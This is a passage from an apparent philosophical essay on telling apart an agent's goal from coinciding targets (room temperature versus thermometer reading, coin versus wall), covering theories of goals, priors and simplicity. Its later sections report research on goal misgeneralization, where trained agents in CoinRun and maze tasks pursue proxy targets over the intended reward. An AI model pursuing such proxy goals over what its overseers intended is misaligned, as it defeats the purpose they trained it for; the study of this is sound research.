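Several criteria can guide the choice of variables. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, reports that the philosopher James Woodward and others consider a variable suitable for studying an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that effect. Philosophers who define causation through interventions also prefer variables that can take any values independently of one another, relations that remain stable as circumstances change, and descriptions with few causal arrows. It also helps if people can measure and change the variables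 in practice.

A list of candidate targets can easily violate independence. Write 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then in all four rows of the truth table,

$$\text{coin} + \text{wall} = (\text{coin or wall}) + (\text{coin and wall}).$$

Suppose the agent wants "coin or wall", every outcome is within reach, and the tester runs ICP with a column for each of the four targets. The set with only the "coin or wall" column passes. The set with the other three columns also passes, because adding "coin" and "wall" and subtracting "coin and wall" reproduces the "coin or wall" column. The two sets share no column, so ICP returns nothing, and the same happens whichever of the four targets the agent wants. The data do identify the target, since a tester who tried the columns one at a time, with enough varied data, would accept only the right one.

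A variable can satisfy these criteria without being the agent's goal. "Coin" and "match" can take any combination of values, and so can "coin" and "wall", so we cannot use independence to choose between those two descriptions. People also often pursue quantities that make poor causal variables, such as an average rating or a total score.

### Ambiguous manipulations

Total cholesterol, the sum of low-density and high-density lipoprotein (LDL and HDL), is a well-known example of a poor causal variable. LDL causes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Dong imagines a clinical trial in which one group keeps a high level of total cholesterol and the other a medium level, and the medium group is 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. This result does not establish the effect of total cholesterol, because a medium total can consist of medium amounts of both LDL and HDL or of much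 LDL and little HDL, and these combinations may affect the heart very differently. The problem would remain even with perfect randomisation and no measurement error.

Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, credit the example to Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who called such a manipulation *ambiguous*. The paper shows that total cholesterol can also mislead researchers who infer causes from observational data. Suppose HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and the researcher observes only the diseases and total cholesterol. The two diseases are independent across all patients, but among patients with the same raised total, the absence of one disease makes the other more likely. A researcher using a standard method would conclude that the diseases cause cholesterol, which reverses the true direction.

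Their remedy is to look for the independent random influences behind each variable. Each disease has some influences of its own, but total cholesterol has only those that reach it through LDL and HDL. Under certain conditions, a variable can be identified as a compound because it has no influences of its own. Whether the compound causes trouble depends on the other variables in the study. Total cholesterol is harmless in a study of how dairy products affect it, but ambiguous in a study of how it affects the heart.

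Dong gives two conditions for an intervention to be well-defined. The effect of interest must be determinate under interventions that we can at least conceive of, and the intervention at hand must let us identify that effect. Total cholesterol fails the first condition, because the effect of raising it on the heart depends on which kind of cholesterol is raised. A tied reading meets the first condition but fails the second. We can conceive of raising the reading without warming the room, and the caretaker would respond to that in some definite way, but the tester's heater always changes both.

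An experiment meant to separate two candidate goals can also be ambiguous. Spirtes shows that a variable recording only whether two others are the same has no unique manipulation, because one can change either of the two and leave the other alone. "Match" is such a variable. One tester asked to separate the coin from the wall might offer the agent only the coin, and another might offer only the wall. An agent that wants "coin or wall" goes for whichever it is offered, so the first tester may report that it wants the coin and the second that it wants the wall.

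## Whether coinciding targets are one goal or two

When a tester cannot separate two candidate goals, the agent may have one of two different goals, with no way to find out which, or it may have a single goal that the tester has described in two ways. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter on evidence that does not decide between theories, makes the same distinction. If you come home to an open balcony door, the wind may have opened it, or your partner may have. These explanations conflict, so it makes sense to ask which is true. A theory stated in Celsius does not conflict with the same theory stated in Fahrenheit, so there is nothing to decide between them. In harder cases it is unclear whether two theories are rivals, because a clever translation might turn one into the other.

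Whether "the caretaker wants a warm room" and "the caretaker wants a high reading" are rival claims depends on what a goal is, and can also depend on why no available environment separates them.

### Why an environment is out of reach

Sometimes two candidate goals could be separated, but nobody has tried. For example, a mouse may have only ever found its cheese in the left-hand corner. Anyone could move the cheese, but until someone does, the tester has no more evidence about which one the mouse is seeking than if the two could not be separated.

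Some environments would separate two candidate goals but are too expensive, immoral or illegal to create. For example, a nurse may want a patient to live, or may want the monitor to keep displaying a pulse. To find out which, a tester would have to create a situation where the nurse could achieve only one of these, which would endanger the patient.

An environment can also be physically impossible because of how the world happens to be arranged. Suppose a crew keeps its spacecraft 150 million kilometres from the sun. The crew may want to stay at that distance from the sun, or from the heaviest body in the solar system. No law of nature requires the sun to be the heaviest body, but nobody can bring in a heavier one.

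Laws of nature make some environments impossible. The energy of a photon, the smallest unit of light, equals its frequency times a constant. A technician adjusting a lamp may want a certain frequency or a certain energy per photon, and any setting that produces one also produces the other. We can describe a world in which the constant is different, but no process in our world could bring it about.

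Finally, an environment that would separate two goals can be logically impossible. A carpenter who makes flat triangular frames with three equal sides may care about the equal sides or about the equal angles, but by a theorem of geometry, any flat triangle with one of these features also has the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why it matters whether a change is merely impossible or incoherent. We know what it would mean to change the moon's orbit, even if no physical process could do so without side effects. But we have no coherent idea of what it would mean to change a raven into a kitten, so we cannot work out what would follow.

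### The argument from utility functions

The simplest argument that tied candidates are one goal comes from decision theory. Suppose two utility functions $U$ and $V$ give the same value to every outcome $o$ that the agent's options can produce. Then for every option $a$ in every reachable environment $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e] = \sum_o P(o \mid a, e)\,U(o) = \sum_o P(o \mid a, e)\,V(o) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid a, e].$$

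Outcomes that the options cannot produce have probability zero and add nothing to either sum. The two functions therefore rank the options the same way, and any rule that turns expected utilities into choices gives the same choices for both. If a goal is whatever ranks an agent's options, $U$ and $V$ are the same goal.

In the room, each outcome consists of a room temperature and a reading. Let $U$ be the negative of the distance between the room temperature and 21 degrees, and let $V$ be the negative of the distance between the reading and 21 degrees.

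| Room temperature | Reading | $U$ | $V$ | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | −6 | −6 | yes |
| 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 15 | 21 | −6 | 0 | no |
| 21 | 15 | 0 | −6 | no |

The functions agree on the outcomes within reach but disagree on the others, so they are different functions, just as $x$ and $|x|$ are different functions even though they are equal for every positive number. The argument shows only that the agent would act the same way under either goal. To conclude that the goals are the same, we also need the premise that a goal is only a ranking of the available options.

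In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. No path leads to cheese, so an observer cannot distinguish a search for cheese from aimless wandering. "Cheese is good", "cheese is bad" and "nothing matters" all rank the paths the same way. If a goal were only a ranking of the available options, a hungry mouse would stop wanting cheese whenever someone emptied the grid and start again when someone refilled it. It is more natural to think that the mouse still has a goal but cannot act on it. The goal-directedness score that MacDermott and colleagues propose is zero here, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that it is zero however the mouse behaves.

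The equation also uses the true probabilities, whereas an agent acts on its beliefs. Suppose the caretaker wrongly believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the needle will stick at 21 tonight while the room cools to 15. The caretaker considers the price of a device that prevents this equal to half a degree of warmth. A caretaker who wants a warm room expects to lose $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$ degrees without the device, and so buys it. A caretaker who wants the needle at 21 expects to lose nothing without it, and so doesn't buy it. The two goals lead to different choices even though the needle never sticks. For the argument to work, $U$ and $V$ must agree on every outcome that the agent considers possible, which may include outcomes that no tester could produce.

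### Goals as relative to a test

Operationalists hold that a claim makes sense, or has a truth value, only when someone can carry out a procedure to test it. An operationalist about goals would therefore say that "the caretaker wants a warm room and not a high reading" is neither true nor false until a tester can separate the two, and that there is only one goal to attribute before then.

Rajcic and Søgaard defend a milder position. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several accounts of an agent's purpose can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. On this view, a tester may describe the goal as either the room temperature or the reading, as long as both descriptions predict equally well, without declaring the two identical.

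Their main argument is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, cheese now, or cheese to eat later. In general, suppose a goal is a state of the world in which the statements $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are true. A tester then has to distinguish it from the more specific goal that also requires $p_{n+1}$. Since one can always add another statement, the list of rival goals never ends. "A room at 21 degrees" might mean the air at head height, the average over the whole room, or the average over an hour. The tester has to stop somewhere, and where depends on the tester's purposes as well as on the caretaker.

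The strict version has the problem of making an agent's goal depend on someone else's equipment. Suppose two testers watch the same caretaker, and only one owns a lamp. If the other tester bought one, the caretaker would acquire a more definite goal without changing in any way. An operationalist can consistently reply that the purchase changes only which questions make sense. But the tester buys the lamp to find out what the caretaker wanted all winter, and the reply makes that purpose hard to understand.

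The milder position avoids this problem because a better test can replace a rough description with a finer one. Rajcic and Søgaard also warn that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence" and may instead be a sign of an inadequate model. So a tester who accepts their view can still say that the lamp reveals something the old description missed, although what it reveals is again the fit between a model and the caretaker.

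### Goals as what the agent would do

On the *dispositional view*, an agent's goal consists in what it would do in all possible environments, including those that nobody can bring about. Two tied candidates are therefore different goals if some possible environment separates them. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a caretaker might likewise be disposed to turn a knob that moves only the needle, even if nobody ever installs one.

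James Woodward's account of causation provides a model for this view. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although there may be no way to change only the moon's pull. If we moved the moon with another massive body, that body would pull on the sea too. Woodward argues that the causal claim is still true, because we can calculate from Newtonian physics what the tides would be if the moon's pull were different. Nancy Cartwright has called accounts like his operationalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the charge because, in such accounts, a causal claim can be true even if nobody can perform the intervention. An intervention need not involve people. A tile that slides off the roof and knocks the thermometer's bulb out of the window may separate the reading from the room temperature as well as any experimenter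 could.

This view makes better sense of experiments than operationalism does. A tester who buys a lamp in spring and sees the caretaker ignore it has learned something that was already true in winter.

But nobody has a theory of the caretaker that compares with Newton's theory of gravity. If we learned one from the reachable environments, the symmetry result would apply to it, so we could not use it to predict what the caretaker would do with the knob. A defender can answer that there can be a fact about which goal the caretaker has even if nobody can discover it. This is a good answer to whether the candidates are one goal or two, but it does not help the tester find out which one the caretaker has.

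Another objection, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a claim about unrealised situations cannot be "barely true", so something about the actual world must make it true. The reply is that an ordinary scientific explanation is usually available. Biochemistry presumably explains why patients would recover after taking a certain drug, and something in the caretaker's brain presumably explains why the caretaker is ready to turn the knob. Metaphysicians have not settled whether one can describe these mechanisms without making further claims about what would happen. Marcellesi, however, argues that Woodward's account is inadequate because it relies on merely possible interventions, and that it cannot easily be repaired.

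A more specific worry about goals is that the caretaker may form one only when asked to choose. A caretaker who has never thought about the difference between the needle and the room may, when shown the knob, think for a minute and decide that the room is what matters. The choice is then no evidence that this goal guided the winter's heating. We could ask instead what the caretaker would choose given last winter's preferences, but if those preferences did not cover the case, the question has no answer. The dispositional view therefore implies that there are two possible goals, but not that every caretaker has exactly one of them.

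The view also depends on what counts as possible. Letting a tester set any variable to any value on paper can give a doubtful result, as in a case described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A conservation law links the spins of two entangled particles, so if we set one spin to a different value on paper, the other must change too, and it would seem that one causes the other. Most physicists deny this. With the technician's lamp, a different constant would change how atoms behave, and with them the lamp and the technician, so nobody can say what the technician would do.

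### Goals as what the agent represents

On the dispositional view, equal sides and equal angles are one goal for a carpenter who makes triangles, because any triangle with one has the other. But the carpenter may measure and think about only the sides, and may never have heard of the theorem that links them to the angles. It seems wrong to say that this carpenter wants equal angles.

Philosophers call a statement *intensional* (with an "s") if replacing a description in it with another description of the same thing can change whether it is true. In a well-known example, King George IV wondered whether Walter Scott was the author of the novel *Waverley*. Scott was the author, but the king did not wonder whether Scott was Scott. Statements about what people want are also intensional. On the *representational view*, this is because an agent's goal depends on which representation of the world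 guides its choices. The view is attractive mainly because it fits how people understand their own intentions. It also explains why the carpenter picks up a ruler and not a protractor.

The carpenter's other work may show whether the carpenter cares about equal sides or equal angles. If a customer orders a four-sided frame, a carpenter who cares about equal sides may build a slanted diamond, while one who cares about equal angles may build an oblong. These frames suggest that the carpenter has a more general preference and applies it to triangles as well, but they do not separate the two targets for triangles.

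Rajcic and Søgaard object that an agent need not fully represent its goal. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus even if she doesn't know it. They add that different systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to infer from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, but they grant that the choice of classifier may explain the result. The classifiers used only the raw weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about other ways of examining a system's internals.

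A more basic problem is that something must determine what a representation is about. Suppose the caretaker's brain has a state that occurs whenever the room and the reading are both at 21 degrees. Calling it a representation of the room assumes an answer to the disjunction and distality problems. One reply is to count the representations before asking what each is about. If the caretaker has separate representations of the dial and the room, it matters which of them guides the heating, even if the two always agree. If one internal state serves for both, the representational view gives no reason to speak of two goals. So with the same dial and room, a caretaker may have two possible goals and a trained pigeon only one.

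### Goals as what the agent was selected for

Many things have a purpose without representing anything. The heart is for pumping blood, not for making a rhythmic sound, although it always does both. On the *historical view*, a thing's purpose depends on why it came to exist or survive, and so does an agent's goal.

*From Toys to Games* describes a toy that Sober used to illustrate the idea. It contains balls of various sizes and colours, and four platforms whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects *for* small size rather than greenness, because a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes.

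Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, sees a conflict between Darwin's theory and anything intensional, including "selection for." If a toy sorts balls by size and only the smallest balls are green, it selects for small size but not for greenness, even though the same balls are small and green. According to Fodor, natural selection cannot make this distinction because, unlike a breeder, it has no mind with which to single out one of the traits. If two traits always occur together, the same animals survive whichever trait helped them.

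In Fodor's version of the toy, round red marbles fall through round holes, and square marbles of other colours do not. Sober quotes Fodor's suggestion that our intuition about shape rests on what would have happened to other marbles. For example, a round green marble would have gone through if there had been one. A "very local law" might support this claim about the toy, but Fodor doubts that biology has general laws that could support similar claims about living things.

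The usual reply is that "selection for" is a claim about causes. A hole stops a square marble because of its shape, not its colour, even if no green marble is round. *From Toys to Games* applies the same test to linked traits, where one contributes to an animal's success and the other is only correlated with it. A contribution to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2010) also rejects the demand for a general law about what all adaptations have in common. Biologists can use specific theories of sex ratios, foraging and cooperation to identify the causes that matter in each area.

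This reply is convincing for marbles, and also for the video game agent that always touches a coin and a wall together. If training rewarded the agent for touching the coin, then touching the wall had no influence on the outcome of training, even though it happened just as often. In that case, only touching the coin explains why the agent is as it is.

The causal test works less well when one target causes the other. Suppose an employer keeps only caretakers whose logged thermometer readings are good. The readings influence the employer directly, but the warmth of the rooms caused the readings, so both helped the caretaker keep the job. If only the most direct cause counts, the caretaker's goal becomes the ink in the log or the pattern of light in the employer's eye. If what the employer wanted counts instead, the caretaker's goal is probably warm rooms. But this explains the caretaker's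 goal in terms of the employer's, and we still have to explain what fixes the employer's goal.

Even the causal test becomes doubtful when a law or theorem ties two features together. A gauge that compares the sides of a triangular frame would accept exactly the same frames, in every possible world, as one that compares the angles. One could still say that the first gauge selects for equal sides, because it doesn't measure the angles. There would be a clearer reason to distinguish the two goals if the gauge's designer had only the sides in mind.

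Another limitation is that an agent may not now pursue what it was selected for. A school may hire a caretaker to keep the pupils warm, but the caretaker may care only about the salary.

### A coin machine moved to Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett devised a case on which these views disagree. A soft-drink machine in the United States goes into a certain state and releases a drink when it detects a disc with the weight, thickness, diameter and material of a quarter. A worthless metal slug sometimes produces the same state, and people call that a mistake. Then someone moves the machine to Panama. American mints struck some of Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard machine cannot tell the two coins apart. It still accepts both, but its new owners regard a US quarter as a slug. The machine is a detector, not an agent, but the question of what its state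 is about resembles the question of what the caretaker wants.

An operationalist would say that whether "it detects quarters" differs from "it detects quarters or quarter-balboas" depends on the coins available for testing. If testers have only quarters and badly made slugs, the two descriptions don't differ. Once a tester inserts a quarter-balboa and the machine accepts it, the second description is better.

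On the dispositional view, moving the machine doesn't change what its state is about, since it would always have accepted both coins. It would also have accepted any slug with the right measurements, so the state is about discs of that kind. This description is accurate but, as in the disjunction problem, it rules out mistakes.

The representational view gives no reason to distinguish the coins either, because the machine enters the same internal state for both. Dennett considers adding a memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 when the machine leaves for Panama. It is hard to see how that number could determine whether accepting the next coin is a mistake.

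The historical view comes closest to how people talk about such machines. The state was about US quarters because people built the machine to detect them. If Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, Dennett thinks it correctly detects a quarter-balboa the first time it accepts one. If the machine went to Panama by accident, its first acceptance there means nothing, though later ones may once people start using it. What the state is about can therefore change while the machine stays the same.

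Many philosophers accept that there may be no fact about which of two coinciding targets is a machine's goal, since a machine's purposes come from the people who make and use it. But some, including John Searle and Fred Dretske, think there is always a fact about what a person's thought means, even if nobody can discover it.

Dennett uses a thought experiment to argue that human purposes are derived, just as a machine's are. Suppose you want to sleep until the year 2401 and build a robot to protect your body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, form alliances with other robots and make its own plans. If machines have only the purposes their makers give them, the robot's purposes all derive from yours, however clever it becomes. But natural selection made human beings in much the same way, as machines that preserve genes, so our purposes derive from natural selection. Natural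 selection has no thoughts, so there is no record of intentions behind what it made. Dennett concludes that when two interpretations of a purpose both have good support and nothing else decides between them, there is no further fact about which is correct, for people as much as for machines.

His opponents can deny that natural selection is the source of what human thoughts are about. Even if they grant it, the conclusion applies better to some agents than to others. Dennett also describes a people who call the explosive gas in their marshes "glug". All the glug they have come across is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, they call it glug too. Nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions settles whether they have made a mistake or whether "glug" covers both gases. A caretaker who has never imagined that a thermometer's needle might not match the room's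 temperature is in a similar position. The comparison fails for a caretaker who already has a plan for broken thermometers, because that plan is a further fact about the caretaker, even if no thermometer ever breaks.

### Whether ties last

Whether tied candidates are one goal or two matters less if an environment that separates them will soon turn up. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about *empirically equivalent* theories, which make the same predictions about everything observable. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that such equivalence may not last, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. New instruments extend what people can observe, and scientists change the additional assumptions they need to derive predictions from a theory. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore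 make different ones later, so anyone who claims that a particular equivalence is permanent has to show it for that case.

History supports them to some extent. According to *Underdetermination in Science*, researchers could not tell from observations for a long time whether light consists of particles or waves, until nineteenth-century experiments seemed to prove that it was a wave. Before researchers discovered the bacterium that causes cholera, the evidence also fitted theories that people inherited the disease or caught it by breathing in decaying matter.

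The argument also applies to goals. Testers acquire new instruments, such as the lamp. They also rely on additional assumptions, such as that the caretaker knows what the lamp does, and they may learn to check these assumptions. Once two goals can be separated, they remain separable, because adding environments never merges two classes.

One reply to Laudan and Leplin is that a theory is in trouble if it always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time. A goal always has such a rival, because the record always fits some grue-like target that switches on a future date. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks scientists need not worry about rivals until someone produces a serious one. That would justify ignoring most grue-like targets, but not the thermometer reading, which is a serious rival to the room temperature. Nearly every sensor provides a similar rival to the quantity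 it measures.

Some ties between hypotheses in physics look permanent. Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moves at a constant speed in some direction. Newton believed it was at rest, although under his own theory no observation could support this over the alternatives. The philosopher John Earman gives an example from general relativity, which allows universes with different overall shapes that even an ideal observer who lived forever could not tell apart.

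Whether two goals can ever be separated depends on why the environment that would separate them is out of reach. Someone can move the cheese tomorrow. A convincing simulator might one day replace the nurse's patient. The spacecraft's crew would have to wait for a heavier body to enter the solar system, and the technician's two targets will keep coinciding unless physicists are wrong about photons. No triangle will ever separate the carpenter's two targets, equal sides and equal angles.

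Laudan and Leplin also argue that evidence can favour one of two theories even while they make the same predictions, for instance if only one follows from a more general theory with independent support. When two targets tie, an operationalist about goals sees no question left to settle with such evidence, but on the other three views there may be one. In the table below, "two" means that an agent could have one target as its goal without the other.

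| Pair of targets | Why the separating environment is out of reach | Operationalism | Dispositional view | Representational view | Historical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheese, corner | nobody has tried it | two | two | two if the mouse represents them separately | two if only one explains the mouse's behaviour |
| living patient, pulse on the monitor | forbidden | one | two | two if the nurse represents them separately | two if training or hiring favoured only one |
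| distance from the sun, distance from the heaviest body | physically impossible | one | two | two if the crew represents them separately | two if training or orders concerned only one |
| frequency, energy per photon | excluded by a law of nature | one | unclear what the technician would do | two if the technician represents them separately | doubtful, unless an employer had only one in mind |
| equal sides, equal angles | logically impossible | one | one | two if the carpenter represents them separately | doubtful, unless a teacher had only one in mind |

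## Evidence that can favour one candidate without a separating intervention

If tied candidates can be two different goals, the agent's choices in the reachable environments do not help determine which one it has. The evidence must come from other sources, such as general views about which goals are likely, the behaviour of similar agents, or the agent's own internal workings.

### Equal likelihoods

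Bayes' rule separates what the data contribute from what the tester believed beforehand. For candidates $X$ and $Y$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(X \mid D)}{P(Y \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid X)}{P(D \mid Y)} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(Y)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio of the probabilities that the two candidates give the data. Each choice is equally probable under either of two tied candidates, so this factor is 1. A tester who thinks before the winter that the room temperature is nine times as likely to be the goal as the reading will still think so in spring, and after fifty more winters.

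Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) apply the same rule to trained programs in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The probability that a program pursues a reward function is proportional to the function's prior probability times the likelihood of the observed behaviour under it. When two candidates make the observed behaviour equally likely, their relative probability depends entirely on the prior, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

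A candidate's probability can still rise when another candidate is ruled out. Suppose the tester assigns a 45 per cent probability to the room temperature being the goal, 5 per cent to the reading and 50 per cent to the electricity bill, and the record then rules out the bill. The probability of the room temperature rises to 90 per cent and that of the reading to 10 per cent. The data eliminated the bill but did not favour the room temperature over the reading, because the ratio between their probabilities stayed at 9 to 1.

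The likelihoods are equal only if the agent would pursue either goal in the same way. Suppose the tester believes that caretakers who want a warm room choose the right option 90 per cent of the time, and that those who want a high reading choose it 99 per cent of the time. This caretaker gets 99 choices out of 100 right. The data favour the high reading as the goal by about 1,250 to 1, enough to overturn the prior. But this support comes entirely from the assumed link between the caretaker's goal and carefulness, which the tester cannot check on this caretaker.

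### Simplicity depends on the language

A common way to choose a prior is to favour simple hypotheses. In one general version, the complexity $K$ of a hypothesis is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest computer program that describes it, and its prior is proportional to $2^{-K}$. If the room goal takes 10 digits and the reading goal takes 13, the prior favours the room goal by 8 to 1. Using this prior means assuming, beyond what the data show, that agents are more likely to have goals with short descriptions.

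Goodman's objection is that length depends on the language. As with "green" and "grue", someone can invent a language with a short word for the reading goal and only a long phrase for the room goal, which reverses the ratio. For any two programming languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. In most research this constant matters little, because enough data will outweigh it. When the candidates are tied, more data cannot separate them, so the choice of language can decide which goal is favoured.

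Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that one can always define a new symbol $\Xi$ so that all of a theory's assumptions reduce to $\Xi = 0$. Every theory then has one short assumption, so counting assumptions cannot favour one theory over another.

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people use for them, and that sharing natural properties makes things genuinely similar. He proposed measuring simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. He also held that if two interpretations of a person fit their behaviour equally well, the better one ascribes thoughts about the more natural properties.

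This would count against grue-like goals, such as the room temperature until the end of 2029 and the reading from then on. It probably also favours room temperature over the position of a needle on a dial, since temperature appears in many physical laws and the dial is a human design. But the tester needs a way to tell which properties are natural, and people often want unnatural things, such as a high score in a game.

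### Direct measurement

Scorzato tries to break the symmetry between green and grue without appealing to natural properties. He starts by requiring that a single direct measurement give a central value and a range of error without gaps. A single thermometer reading can be $20 \pm 1$ degrees, but not "either $20 \pm 1$ or $30 \pm 1$".

Suppose someone measures the colour of a green emerald close to the date in the definition of "grue", with a small error in both the colour and the time. The possible results form one block in terms of green and blue, but split into two in terms of grue and bleen, because a green emerald is grue just before the date and bleen just after it. One can therefore calculate grue from a colour and a time, but cannot measure it directly with the same precision.

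Scorzato argues that a device built to detect grue directly would either be less accurate or require new physical laws with an additional measurable quantity, and so a more complex theory. He concedes that the requirement alone is not enough, because it would exclude respectable theories about things nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and would admit a simple rule with a long list of exceptions. He therefore combines it with a measure of complexity, the length of a theory's assumptions in its shortest equivalent formulation, where equivalent formulations must also predict the same measurements with the same precision. This excludes the $\Xi$ trick, because $\Xi$ usually cannot be measured directly.

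The proposal does little to favour either candidate in the thermometer example. Room temperature and the thermometer's reading both have ordinary error ranges, so neither has an advantage. Even the goal that switches from one to the other in 2030 is hard to exclude in a room where the two match. At midnight on the switch date, a tester unsure of the exact time does not know which quantity to record, but both have the same value, so the error range does not split. It would split only in a separating environment, for example if a lamp had warmed the thermometer to 21 degrees in a room at 15.

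Scorzato offers his measure as an accurate description of how scientists choose between theories, and does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to succeed in future. His measure may therefore explain why a tester ignores grue-like goals, but it is not evidence that agents lack them.

### Agents that make mistakes

The case for simplicity is weaker still if the agent may be irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and tries to recover both $R$ and $p$.

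Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Observing the agent in more environments does not remove this ambiguity. The caretaker who heats the room on cold days could have any of these combinations:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| usually picks good options | a warm room |
| usually picks bad options | a cold room |
| follows a fixed list of actions | none |
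| takes whatever pays most at once | to do exactly what the caretaker does |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible first row is not the simplest. Any combination that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. A short instruction can build either of the last two rows from a description of the behaviour, so both are close to that minimum and among the simplest combinations in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses two signs.

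A realistic account of a person must also describe their errors in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. An account of these people would have to specify how large the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as an error also vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the sensible combination is more complex than the degenerate ones, but their argument for this is qualitative and they state it as a conjecture.

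People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which do not come from observation or simplicity alone. One such assumption is that people usually try to get what they want and often succeed. That would rule out the caretaker who heats the room in order to make it cold, but it would not show whether the caretaker cares about the room or the reading, because the caretaker succeeds equally well at both. To tell these apart, a tester needs a more specific assumption, such as that people care more about comfort than about dials. This is reasonable for most people but has no obvious equivalent for a machine.

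### What similar agents learned

For an agent that learns, the relevant measure of a goal's simplicity is how easy the agent's design and training make it to learn. Researchers call a tendency to learn some things more easily than others an *inductive bias*. Langosco and colleagues expect a program to learn a substitute for the intended goal if the substitute relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Experiments can investigate a learner's bias, unlike the tester's preference for one language.

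The video game with the coin and the wall has a real counterpart, CoinRun. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained a small neural network to play it. The agent started on the left, avoided enemies and obstacles, and received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

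A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such a test needs a baseline. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. Without that comparison, the trained agent's score might suggest that it wanted the coin. According to the paper, the trained agent plausibly did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It ran past the coin when the coin was not in its way.

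When the agent went to the end of the level, its goal might have been to touch the wall or to go as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The network had a second output, the *critic*, which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall, before passing through it, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The same training had therefore produced actions that favoured moving right and estimates that favoured touching the wall, and neither favoured the coin.

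The researchers also tested colour against shape in a maze. The first account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), describes an agent trained to reach a yellow gem. When the agent was then offered a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went for the star. The published paper instead describes an agent trained with a yellow diagonal line, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem.

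Testers could detect these preferences only because they could move the coin, make the wall permeable, or offer colour and shape separately. During training, an agent that wanted the coin and one that wanted to go right would have earned the same rewards. If testers had been unable to build the other levels, even a perfect record of training would not have shown which goal the agent had.

### From one agent to another

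Such experiments can provide a prior for agents that nobody can test. Suppose researchers train 100 copies of an agent and find that 90 follow colour and 10 follow shape. A prior of 9 to 1 in favour of colour is then reasonable for another copy from the same training process. Likewise, someone who isn't allowed to bring a lamp into this caretaker's building could study caretakers elsewhere. Both inferences assume that the untested agent resembles the tested ones in the ways that matter.

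Even small changes can affect the result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They first trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the earlier work, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

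The explanation is that the agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. One that has learned to look for brightness in the green grid will also go to a green line, which makes it look as if it prefers shape. On a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between these two lines explained about 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

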